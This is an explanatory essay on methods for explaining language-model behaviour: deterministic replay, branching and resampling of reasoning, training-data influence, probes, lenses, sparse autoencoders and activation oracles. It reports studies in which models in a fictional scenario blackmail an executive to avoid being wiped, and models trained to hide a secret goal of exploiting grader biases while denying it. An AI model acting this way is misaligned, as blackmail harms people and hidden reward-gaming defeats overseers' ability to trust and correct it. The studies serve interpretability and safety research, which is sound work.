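He and his colleagues trained 30 small networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were right every time, but the smallest set of units sufficient for the task contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Language models also varied in a task about names, where OpenAI's original small GPT-2 needed three attention heads to carry the answer, while five models of the same design, trained from different seeds, each needed two.

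These counts depend on the threshold. Over the second half of one GPT-2 model's training, the success rate of its best pair of heads moved between 93.7 and 96.3 per cent. With a threshold of 95 per cent, its circuit went from two heads to three and back to two, although the model's accuracy on the task hardly changed. A reader who saw only the circuit sizes might think the model had reorganised itself twice.

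The researchers then tested seven larger language models, with up to 7.6 billion weights. Before each test they registered the claim, such as "at most three heads are enough", and predicted how many interventions it would take. They established 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each, and the number used fell within the predicted range 89 per cent of the time. All three failures involved the smallest model and a threshold of 98 per cent. The most frequently tested sets succeeded between 98.04 and 98.10 per cent of the time. By the formula above, a true rate of 98.04 per cent would have required more than 700,000 interventions, and the limit was 200,000.

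Showing that no smaller set would do takes much more work than showing that a set is enough, because the researchers have to rule out every alternative. Testing all the pairs of heads in a model took between 110,000 and 330,000 interventions. The researchers determined the exact size of the circuit in only six of the 16 combinations of model and task.

One such task was naming the capitals of 67 countries. Three models from the same family were at least 99.9 per cent accurate, but the circuit had two heads in the middle-sized model and three in each of the others. These results partly answer Lillicrap and Kording. No short rule generates the world's capitals, so a full description of what the model stores would have to list them. But replacing the output of the same few heads usually made the model name another country's capital, and this can be stated in one sentence. It shows which heads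 carry the information that selects the answer, but not what they compute or how the weights store the capitals.

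## What exact copies and a known training history add

Locating a circuit can take hundreds of thousands of interventions and still not show what the circuit computes. Behaviour analysts would rather control the machine's circumstances. Lanovaz argues that scientists who ran enough experiments and knew all of a machine's initial conditions should be able to predict its behaviour. He notes that experimenters have no such control over living organisms, which differ in their genes and earlier experiences. A researcher with full access can start any number of machines from identical conditions, and may know everything that went into their training. If that is enough to explain the machines' behaviour, researchers don't need to examine their internal states.

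### Saving and restoring a machine

To save a language model with fixed weights partway through a reply, a researcher who has the model needs to store only the text so far and the state of the random number generator. Any number of copies can resume the reply later, because each can recompute the activations from the text. An agent is harder to save because its behaviour also depends on files, web pages and other programs that its earlier actions may have changed.

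When a doctor gives a patient a drug, nobody can see how the same patient would have done that day without it. Medical trials deal with this by comparing groups of patients, and reversal designs by comparing one subject at different times. A researcher who can copy the subject exactly can instead treat one copy and leave the other untreated. The two copies have the same past up to the treatment, so the untreated one serves as the control.

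Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, used this idea to study simple agents moving around a grid. They treated chance as one more input. If *m* is the agent's memory, *o* its latest observation, *a* its action and *ω* the random seed, then

m(t) = M(m(t−1), o(t), ω) and a(t) = A(m(t), ω).

With the seed fixed, these equations always give the same result, so the simulator can rewind a run to any step, change one thing and continue as a new branch.

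Déletang and colleagues also worked out how an analyst has to answer a counterfactual question without a simulator. In their example, an agent goes through the only open gate and takes a red pill rather than a green one, and the analyst wants to know whether it would also have taken the red pill if the other gate had been open. Someone with full access can reset the run, open the other gate and see what the agent does. The researchers instead assumed that the agent was one of two known types, one preferring red pills and the other green, and calculated a 99.2 per cent chance that it would have taken red. Psychologists have to answer such questions about a particular person in much the same way, from what they know about similar people.

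A saved copy can match the original's stored data and still omit something that affects behaviour. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested copies of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a language model. They saved 24 states, and the stored data in every restored copy matched the original exactly. When tools failed 5 per cent of the time, the restored copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states. When tools failed 20 per cent of the time, they differed in 20 of the 24.

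The copies did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so they all restarted the sequence from the same wrong place. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position too, the copies exactly matched a run that had never stopped. The researchers needed that comparison to find the fault, because five copies of the same state always agreed with each other and the final scores were the same in every case.

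### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Rounding can also prevent exact repetition, and it can change a model's text substantially. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it rounds 1,234 back to 1,230, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s together first, it then adds 8 to 1,230 and rounds 1,238 to 1,240.

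*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that varying batch size is the main reason a language model can reply differently to the same prompt even without random sampling. A server groups users' requests into batches, and the software divides long sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's requests can affect a user's reply even though no information passes between them. Engineers often blame the unpredictable order in which a graphics processor's many cores finish their work, but a processor that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same numbers every time.

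The laboratory gave a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero, so that the program always chose the most probable token. This should have produced the same reply every time, but it produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Once two replies differ by a token, the model has different text to continue from, so a tiny rounding difference can change everything that follows.

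The remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This meant rewriting three operations that involve long sums: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. Afterwards all 1,000 replies were identical. The fix makes the model slower. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, standard software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests, while the first version of the fix took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, another program for running language models, built on the same work. Even with the fix, a different processor or software version may give a different result.

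A researcher who runs the model on their own hardware can therefore repeat a run exactly if they are willing to use the extra resources. Users of a commercial service usually can't, because they don't control the batches. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish experiments that need an exact replay from those that only need the restored runs to have the same range of outcomes as the original. For the second kind, a researcher can leave the randomness in and run each condition many times.

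### Branching from a saved point

In a branching experiment, the researcher saves a run partway through, changes one sentence or event, and resumes the run many times from both the changed and unchanged versions. For example, in *Bridge Evidence* (2026), researchers delete one of the ten documents that an agent's search returned, then replay the rest of the task to see whether the agent needed that document.

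Here is an invented example. An agent orders stock for a shop, and one of its emails includes the sentence "The supplier may raise its prices next month." The researcher saves the run just after the agent reads the email, makes a second version without the sentence, and resumes 200 runs from each. The agent places a large order in 120 of the runs with the sentence (60 per cent) and 70 of those without it (35 per cent). The difference is 25 percentage points, with a standard error of

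√(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.35 × 0.65/200) = 0.048,

or 4.8 points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from about 15.5 to 34.5 points. With only 20 runs in each condition and the same percentages, it would extend from about −5 to 55, and the sentence might have had no effect at all.

One run of each version would be even weaker evidence. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a coding agent that fixed a bug after reading a test file, but failed in a branch where it read the documentation instead. The paper warns that a single pair of random continuations doesn't establish what the choice of file contributed.

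The researcher also has to choose a comparison for the change. In the stock example, deleting the sentence also shortens the email, so a careful researcher would add a third version with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend such controls and list experiments that change where a statement seems to come from. In one by Chen and colleagues, models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a false claim when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or a stored memory than when the same words appeared in the model's own reasoning.

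Restarting a run can itself change the outcome. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) asks one model to find another's mistake and replace a single action. It runs the replacement five times, then replays the original action five times through the same restoring procedure. If the agent succeeds three times with the replacement (60%) and once with the original action (20%), the repair is credited with the difference of 40 percentage points.

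### Resampling written reasoning

A researcher can easily branch a model's written reasoning by cutting it off after any sentence and letting the model continue. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Anchors*, using a 14-billion-weight model and ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect response, then compared 100 continuations that kept a given sentence with 100 in which the model wrote that sentence afresh. They counted only new sentences that differed enough in meaning from the original, because a paraphrase would not show what happens when the idea is missing.

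One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which needs only three digits, and each of the other four 6s takes four. The model at first counted four binary digits for every base-16 digit, which gives 20. Between sentences 6 and 12, its chance of eventually getting the right answer fell steadily. In sentence 13 it set out to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and its chance rose sharply. Researchers who stop a model after each sentence and demand an answer would miss this rise, because the model has not yet done the calculation that the sentence starts.

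Across the 20 responses, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier steps affected the answer more than those that recalled facts or did calculations. The calculations were often necessary, but earlier text had usually already determined that the model would do them. The method takes a lot of computation, since an average response had 144 sentences and testing every one would take about 14,400 continuations. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved only some of the time, and they acknowledge that the method can underrate a sentence when the model can reach the same answer in several ways.

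A model may also write a deleted idea again a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by resampling until the idea no longer reappeared. They tested four models in a fictional scenario where a company's AI assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it that afternoon and is having an affair. They took 20 responses from each model in which it chose blackmail. Some of these included statements that the assistant's own survival came first, which might seem to explain the blackmail.

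The statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them, and removing them made almost no difference to what the models did. Their effect was around 0.001 to 0.003, on a scale where zero means identical outcomes. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. This is evidence against the stated motive being the cause, but Macar and colleagues warn that it does not rule out self-preservation, because a model could represent a motive internally without writing it down. Other tests are needed to determine whether written reasoning is faithful to the computation behind it.

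The wording of an inserted sentence also affects the result. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten doubts or ethical objections into the reasoning, the rate of blackmail changed little. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail altogether. The handwritten sentences often fitted the surrounding text badly, and the reasoning that followed either did not take them into account or soon contradicted them. An experimenter who tried only handwritten sentences might have concluded that doubts and objections have little effect on blackmail.

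### Pushing an agent off course

Déletang and colleagues had used the same approach on their much simpler agents. In one experiment, a patch of grass or sand at the start of a corridor indicated whether the agent should turn left or right at the far end. The agent could see only the squares next to it, so the patch was out of view by the time the agent reached the turn. One agent had an internal memory and the other had none, yet both turned the correct way at least 97 per cent of the time.

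The researchers then interrupted each run partway along the corridor and pushed the agent to the opposite wall. The agent with a memory still turned the right way 99.6 per cent of the time. The success rate of the agent without one fell to 10.7 per cent after one cue and 0.4 per cent after the other. That agent had been walking along the wall on the side where it needed to turn, so its position recorded which way to go. The researchers could tell where each agent kept the information without reading any activations, but not which values in the first agent's memory held it or how the network used them.

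### Checkpoints and the text behind an answer

Checkpoints let researchers apply similar methods to training. They give every checkpoint the same test and look for when a behaviour appears. If a model cannot name the capital of Peru at one checkpoint but can at the next, researchers can look up the text it processed in between. That text may run to billions of tokens, though, and it may have had an effect only because of what the model had learned earlier. A pass mark can also make a small change look sudden, as it did with circuit size in He and colleagues' GPT-2 model.

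Branching from a checkpoint by continuing the training on different text is more informative. For this, the researcher needs the weights as well as the training program's running averages of recent gradients, its place in the data and its position in the random sequence. A branch that lost any of these might differ from the original run for reasons unrelated to the new text, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp's copies did.

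To trace an answer back to the training text, a researcher searches that text for distinctive phrases from the answer. Anyone can do this with a model like Olmo 3, whose training text is public. A match shows that the model could have learned the phrase there, but not that it did. For example, many biographies must contain Feynman's date and place of birth, and a search would return them all without showing which ones influenced the answer. Finding no match is also inconclusive, because the model could have learned the fact from a paraphrase or a translation.

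### Estimating a document's influence

Influence estimates try to say how much an answer would change if a document had been missing from the training text. Suppose *f* is the quantity of interest, such as the logit of "Queens" after the words about Feynman's birth. The usual formula estimates the change in *f* from removing one of *n* documents as

(1/n) × g(f) · H⁻¹ g(z).

Here g(f) is the gradient of *f* with respect to the weights, and g(z) is the gradient of the model's error on the document. *H* is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the error on the whole training text rises as the weights move in each direction. A document scores highly if it moves the weights in a direction that affects the answer but raises the error on the rest of the text only slightly.

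A model with a single weight shows how the estimate works. Suppose training sets the weight to the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which is 4. The error on a number is half its squared distance from the weight, so the gradient for 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and *H* is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 10 will change the weight by −6/5 = −1.2. The actual change is −1.5, because the other four numbers average 2.5. The estimate has the right sign but is too small, because it treats the removal as a slight adjustment.

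For a model with 8 billion weights, *H* would have 64 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the error, but developers usually stop well before that. Repeated facts are also hard to trace to their sources. If a thousand biographies give Feynman's birthplace, removing any one would change almost nothing, so each gets a tiny score even if the model learned the fact entirely from them.

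### Retraining with different data

Researchers can test such estimates directly by training one model with certain data and another without it, then comparing the two. Déletang and colleagues did this on a small scale with pairs of agents, training one on a restricted set of situations and the other on the full range. Both agents in each pair did well in ordinary tests that resembled the restricted training. The table shows what happened when the researchers changed the situation.

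| Restricted training | Test | Agent with restricted training | Agent with full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor type always matched the pill's side | Goes to the pill's side when the pill moves independently of the floor | 47–54% | 99.6% |
| Reward always in the south of the room | Collects a reward in the north | 23.0% | 98.5% |
| Door always closed | Picks up the key when the door is already open | 99.6% | 51.3% |

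In the first test, the agent with restricted training followed the floor almost every time and ignored the pill. In the second, it did better in the west and east of the room (71.1 and 50.7 per cent) than in the north, so what it had learned carried over to new places, but less well the farther they were from the south. Each difference in behaviour is what one would expect from the difference in training, so the training data is a convincing cause.

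Seeds can also affect what a model learns, so a more thorough experiment would train several models with different seeds on each dataset. That is affordable for agents on a grid. Ettinger and colleagues estimate a cost of 2.75 million dollars for their largest Olmo 3 model, so five models for each of two datasets would cost 27.5 million. Fine-tuning a finished model on the extra data costs less, but data added at the end of training may not have the same effect as data mixed in from the start.

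Small numerical differences can matter during training as well. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training rewards the good ones. The software that generated the answers computed slightly different probabilities from the software that updated the weights. In a run that left this mismatch uncorrected, the rewards collapsed partway through. They did not collapse in a run that corrected for the mismatch, or in one that made the two calculations identical. The lab describes only three runs, but they show why repeating a training history exactly may require the software that did the arithmetic as well as the data and the seed.

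### How far outside study can go

Behaviourists can count most of this evidence as their own. Déletang and colleagues found what controlled an agent's choices and linked this to its training without looking inside the agent. Bogdan and colleagues used resampling to show which sentence rescued an answer, which required only restarting the model from a chosen piece of text. These experiments answer questions about what caused a particular choice, which behaviour analysts can rarely settle in people.

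Experiments on exact copies still depend on someone thinking of the right thing to change. Déletang and colleagues could see that floor type might matter because the room contained little else, and they acknowledge that such factors will often be harder to spot. A researcher can put a reward in every quarter of a room, but cannot try every sentence a language model might read. In untested cases, an explanation based only on behaviour depends on those cases resembling the tested ones.

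Researchers who study a model's internal states need exact copies as much as behaviourists do, because they want to change one activation and keep everything else the same. They would also ask how sentence 13 affected the hundreds of tokens after it. Bogdan and colleagues found attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, often the planning ones, and disabling these heads reduced accuracy more than disabling other heads at random. But the attention a sentence got from these heads correlated only weakly with its measured effect on later sentences (0.22, where 1 is perfect), and they acknowledge that a sentence's position in the text may distort this measure. Even a full account of the heads would not explain why training produced them.

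People who doubt that complete records explain anything can make the same complaint about training records. One person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 30,000 years to read the text from Olmo 3's main training stage. Lillicrap and Kording hoped that the training procedure would be easier to understand than the finished network. This is true of the agent that always fetches the key, because one sentence about closed doors explains its habit. That explanation works because the experimenters made two training sets that differed in one respect. A language model's developers, however, collect text for many purposes at once, and most of the model's habits could have come from any of millions of documents.

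## Whether internal states can be read

The internal states behind an answer are far easier to store than a training record, but they have no labels. To interpret them, a researcher needs a read-out, which is a method for inferring what information the activations carry. Neuroscientists face a similar task when they decode speech from brain recordings. Read-outs for language models differ mainly in how much the researcher has to decide in advance. A probe is built to detect one chosen property, while the newest decoders can be asked almost any question.

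### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small statistical model that tests whether activations carry a particular property, such as whether a sentence is about the past. If *h* is the list of activations at one layer and token, the probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and uses the sigmoid function σ to turn the total into a probability. With activations (2, −1), weights (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −1, the total is 1.5 and the probability is about 0.82.

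To train the probe, a researcher might run 2,000 sentences through the model, save the activations at the last token of each sentence, and label each one 1 if it is about the past and 0 if not. A program then adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The language model's weights stay the same.

A linear probe with 4,096 input activations can nearly always reproduce any set of labels, even random ones, for up to 4,097 training examples. The researcher therefore has to test the probe on new sentences.

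According to Barez and colleagues, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to look for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length in networks' activations. A probe's success doesn't show that the network has learned grammar, because the probe may have learned it instead. The activations at a token usually identify the word, so a probe trained to tell nouns from verbs could memorise that "river" is a noun and "arrive" is a verb.

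A control task measures how much a probe can memorise. The researcher gives each word a fixed random label, such as A for "river" and B for "arrive". They then train the same kind of probe to predict these labels and test it on new sentences that contain the same words. The network cannot have learned the labels, because the researcher made them up afterwards, so any accuracy above chance must come from the probe memorising them.

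A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a complicated probe gets 97 per cent of nouns and verbs right and 92 per cent of the random labels, while a linear probe gets 95 and 70 per cent. Their selectivities are 5 and 25 points, so the linear probe's result is better evidence that the network represents the distinction, although its accuracy is slightly lower.

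Control tasks don't reveal whether the training examples were badly chosen. If most of the training sentences about the past also contain a date, the probe may have learned to detect dates. The researcher can check by testing the probe on sentences about the past that don't contain a date and sentences about the future that do.

### Turning a middle layer into words

A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. The logit lens needs no labels, because it uses the step by which the model itself turns activations into words. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, W_U, that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives the logits. The logit lens does the same with the stream from an earlier layer:

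lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h)),

where norm is the model's usual normalisation step.

Suppose the stream has two values and the vocabulary has three tokens, "red", "Mars" and "the", with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Without the normalisation, a middle layer with the values (0.5, 2) gives scores of 0.5, 2 and −0.5, so "Mars" has the highest probability, 0.77. If the last layer has the values (3, 1), "red" has the highest probability, 0.88. A researcher might infer that the model worked out which planet a question was about before it worked out the planet's colour.

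Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found this sequence in a real model. The logit lens gave "Mars" and then "red" in the later layers, but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in the earlier ones. The logit lens assumes that the residual stream represents information the same way at every layer, which is roughly true near the end of a model and false near the beginning.

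One remedy is to train a correction for each layer so that the lens's words closely match the model's final prediction. This "tuned lens" predicts the output well but can hide the steps leading to it. In the same example, it gave "red" from about two-fifths of the way through the model, and "Mars" was never its top word. Gurnee and colleagues traced its better predictions in the earliest layers to a constant it added whatever the input.

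### Words the model is disposed to say

Gurnee and colleagues, whose work Anthropic published in July 2026, corrected the lens without training it to predict the output. They calculated how a small change in the stream at layer ℓ and token *t* would affect the last layer's stream at that token and all later ones, then averaged the result over 1,000 passages of text:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t.

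The Jacobian lens multiplies the activations by this matrix first:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) · h)).

This method would be the logit lens if J(ℓ) left every list of values unchanged. Averaging over many passages matters because an activation may make a word more likely in one sentence for reasons specific to that sentence. The method picks out words that the activation would tend to make more likely, now or later, across many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues call such representations "verbalizable".

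The researchers tested the method mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the key experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. To compare the lenses, they assembled six sets of prompts. Each prompt required a known intermediate step that appeared in neither the prompt nor the expected output. The Jacobian lens recovered these steps best in all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest in two sets and substantial in the other four.

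One of their examples shows intermediate results that a behaviour analyst would have to infer. They gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and tracked how the lens ranked 21, 42 and 49. The numbers reached the top rank in the order a person would calculate them: 21 about 71 per cent of the way through the model, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers.

Another prompt was a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens gave "spider", a word that was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations that stood for "spider" with the part for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 two-step questions like this, such swaps produced the expected answer 54 per cent of the time in Haiku and 70 per cent in each of the larger models. Although many swaps failed, enough worked that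 the words are unlikely to be accidental associations.

The lens still gives an incomplete picture. Its words are mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the model, and some later positions are also unreadable. It lists single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are related. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 words are active, and together they account for no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

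Outsiders can test the method on open models, because Gurnee and colleagues released their code and prompts.

### Sparse autoencoders

The rest of the activations may carry information that has no one-word name. Researchers look for it with sparse autoencoders, which try to undo superposition by describing each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. The encoder turns the activations *h* into feature values *f*, and the decoder tries to rebuild *h* from them:

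f = ReLU(W_e · h + b_e) and ĥ = W_d · f + b_d.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A program trains both parts to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|.

The reconstruction term, on the left, is the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The sparsity term adds up the sizes of all the feature values, which penalises using many features. The researcher chooses λ to balance the two terms. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, usually with its length fixed at 1. Otherwise, training could shrink the penalty by making the feature values tiny and the columns very long.

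If the activations are (3, 4) and λ = 0.1, two features along the axes could rebuild them exactly with values of 3 and 4, for a sparsity penalty of 0.7. A single feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) could do it with a value of 5 and a penalty of 0.5, so if this combination is common, training will favour a feature for it. The best value is 4.95, because lowering it from 5 adds 0.0025 in reconstruction error but reduces the penalty by 0.005. This form of the penalty therefore makes features look a little weaker than they are. Some newer designs avoid this by limiting the number of active features instead.

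Training does not label the features. To label one, researchers usually run a lot of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and ask another language model what they have in common. The resulting label can be wrong. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), this procedure labelled one feature as expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting, but further tests showed that the feature responded mainly to informal French.

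One program tests the labels given to a model's internal features. It writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 similar ones that should not, checks the activations, and revises the label where it fails. For one feature, the program never settled on a single description, because code and equations fitted about as well as medical research, so it flagged the feature as having several meanings.

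On the researchers' seven measures, a revised label scored best for 64 per cent of features when GPT-4o mini wrote the labels, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet. But the program could revise each original label up to four times. With four revisions, if all five labels were equally good, a revision would score best 80 per cent of the time by chance. The French example is therefore better evidence for revising labels than these percentages are.

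Even well-labelled features may not be the best tool for a practical task. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers tried using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Simple linear probes on the original activations did better, especially on kinds of request that had not appeared in training. This is probably because autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly and may lose information a probe could use.

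The task suited probes because the researchers knew what they wanted to find and had labelled examples of it. Sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding properties that nobody has thought to label. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's program can take a request such as "find features related to Spanish" and search for candidate features, though it discards at least 96 per cent of those it first finds.

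### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a model that answers questions in ordinary sentences about a model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they want to study. They run the original model on some text and save its activations. Then they give the oracle a prompt with a row of placeholder tokens for these activations, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

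After the oracle's second layer, they add one saved list of activations, *v*, to the oracle's own stream, *h*, at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖.

This scales the saved activations to the same overall size as the oracle's own. If *h* is (6, 8), its length is 10, so a saved list of (0, 200) becomes (0, 10), and adding it to *h* gives (6, 18). The oracle then continues as usual and writes an answer.

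Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about hidden instructions for the model to behave in a certain way, for instance like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it received. This last kind needs no human labels, because the text contains the answers. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-weight model took only ten hours on one high-end processor.

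An oracle can give a fluent answer that is wrong or too vague to check. Its answer can also be correct without revealing anything about the model's internal state, because the oracle may reconstruct the input text from the activations and base its answer on that text. This problem is called text inversion. For example, an oracle that recovers the user's message "My flight leaves at six and I'm still at home" can report that the user is in a hurry, but so could anyone who read the message.

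In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce all three problems. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 divide a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also trained the oracle on more of the model's own writing, gave it activations from five layers at once, and added those activations at twice the strength.

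On the researchers' own tests, where zero means no better than chance, these changes raised the overall score from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions made the largest difference. A similar score for giving specific descriptions rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal, though they found the new oracle much easier to use.

An oracle's activations could also contain more than its answers showed. On one task, the original oracle's yes-or-no answers were right only 50 per cent of the time because it tended to say "No" to everything. But its "Yes" score was usually higher when "Yes" was correct, and ranking the cases by the difference between its "Yes" and "No" scores gave an AUC-ROC of 0.83.

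Asking the oracle the same question repeatedly helps to filter out made-up answers. When it had to name a secret word, it was right 46.6 per cent of the time. Accepting an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed raised its accuracy to 94.3 per cent, but fewer than a fifth of cases met that standard.

Bauer and colleagues also trained their oracles for particular tasks, but these oracles never beat simple linear probes. They add that in many settings, a researcher could learn as much by reading the model's written reasoning. They expect oracles to be most useful for open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of argument, and for models that do much of their reasoning without writing it down.

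They are more hopeful about natural language autoencoders, another 2026 development. These also rebuild activations, but do so from a written description. A description that omits something important should produce a poor reconstruction, so the method can be trained without human answers. Gurnee and colleagues warn that methods that produce free text, including this one, carry an extra risk of stating things that are not in the activations.

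### Testing read-outs on planted secrets

To check a read-out, a researcher needs to know the true state independently. One way is to train the model to have a known state. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 model, each fine-tuned to help users guess a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. They collected activations while each model responded to prompts that did not contain its word, then asked the oracle what the word was. They had never trained the oracle on activations from a fine-tuned model.

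The oracle named the right word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used internal states. In another test, a 70-billion-weight Llama model followed a coded instruction without admitting to it. The oracle identified the instruction 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier internal method. A third set of models gave answers suited to a man or a woman while denying that they knew the user's gender. The oracle again beat the earlier internal methods, the best of which used sparse autoencoders.

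Internal access was not always necessary. One simple method had the model finish a user's message that began "The secret is", and on one of the three tasks this did better than the oracle.

Gurnee and colleagues used a model that earlier researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the programs that grade its answers, and to hide this goal from users. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes. The Jacobian lens listed "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words even when the prompt was a multiplication problem. It listed neither word for a comparison model without the hidden goal, and the logit lens found neither in the model that had the goal. Without the comparison model, a lens that listed "bias" for every model would look successful.

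However, the researchers knew which two words to look for. Someone who did not know would have had to notice them in a list that was mostly words such as "chat", "assistant" and "prompt".

Read-outs may do better on planted states than on natural ones, because fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave unusually obvious traces. To reduce this risk, the fine-tuning material for the secret-word and gender models was 90 per cent ordinary conversation. Planting a state also doesn't fully establish the right answer, because the experimenter knows what the training rewarded but not exactly what the model learned. For example, a model could give good hints about "moon" by representing tides, night and astronauts, and an oracle that correctly reported those would get no credit.

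Researchers may have no known correct answer against which to check a report about a natural state. If an oracle reports that a model was unsure of a date when it gave an answer, the researcher can check whether the model gives different dates when asked again, or whether it expressed doubt in its written reasoning. But a model can do either for other reasons, and an oracle that had only reconstructed the text might have made the same guess. Parents who teach a child the word "toothache" have a similar problem, because they can't feel the child's pain and have to judge from what the child says and does.

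Multi-step sums fall in between. A researcher knows that 21 is a sensible intermediate step towards 49, but the model could have used another method, as the networks that added on a clock face did.

### Information that is present but unused

Even a correct read-out may find information that doesn't affect the behaviour. Suppose the residual stream holds the values (3, 4), and every later part of the network multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 0. A probe could read the second value perfectly, yet changing it from 4 to 40 would not change the output. Real networks can carry such unused values because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it.

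Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in Sonnet 4.5. They gave it different tasks on short passages whose language was obvious but never named. The lens listed the language's name about equally often in every task. The researchers then replaced the part of the activations that stood for that name with the part for another language. The table shows the results for a Spanish passage when they swapped in French.

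| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it included a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

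Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer that involved naming the language or reasoning about it, but had almost no effect on how the model continued the passage or whether it noticed a foreign sentence. To keep writing in Spanish, the model must still have used some information about the language, evidently from activations that the swap did not change. A researcher who saw "Spanish" in the lens would therefore have been wrong to conclude that it explained the Spanish continuation.

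A read-out can also miss information that the model uses. In another experiment, the model continued passages with lines of a fixed width, which required tracking how many characters it had written. It broke the lines in about the right places, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer.

A probe can mix information that the Jacobian lens can express in words with information that it cannot. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for the unspoken step by averaging activations from different prompts that implied it. They then split the probe's direction into a verbal part, which the lens could express in words and which typically made up 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the verbal part changed the answer as expected 61 per cent of the time.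 Swapping the remainder did so 28 per cent of the time, and 6 per cent when the researchers also held the verbal part at its original value.

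## Whether a state that can be read causes the behaviour

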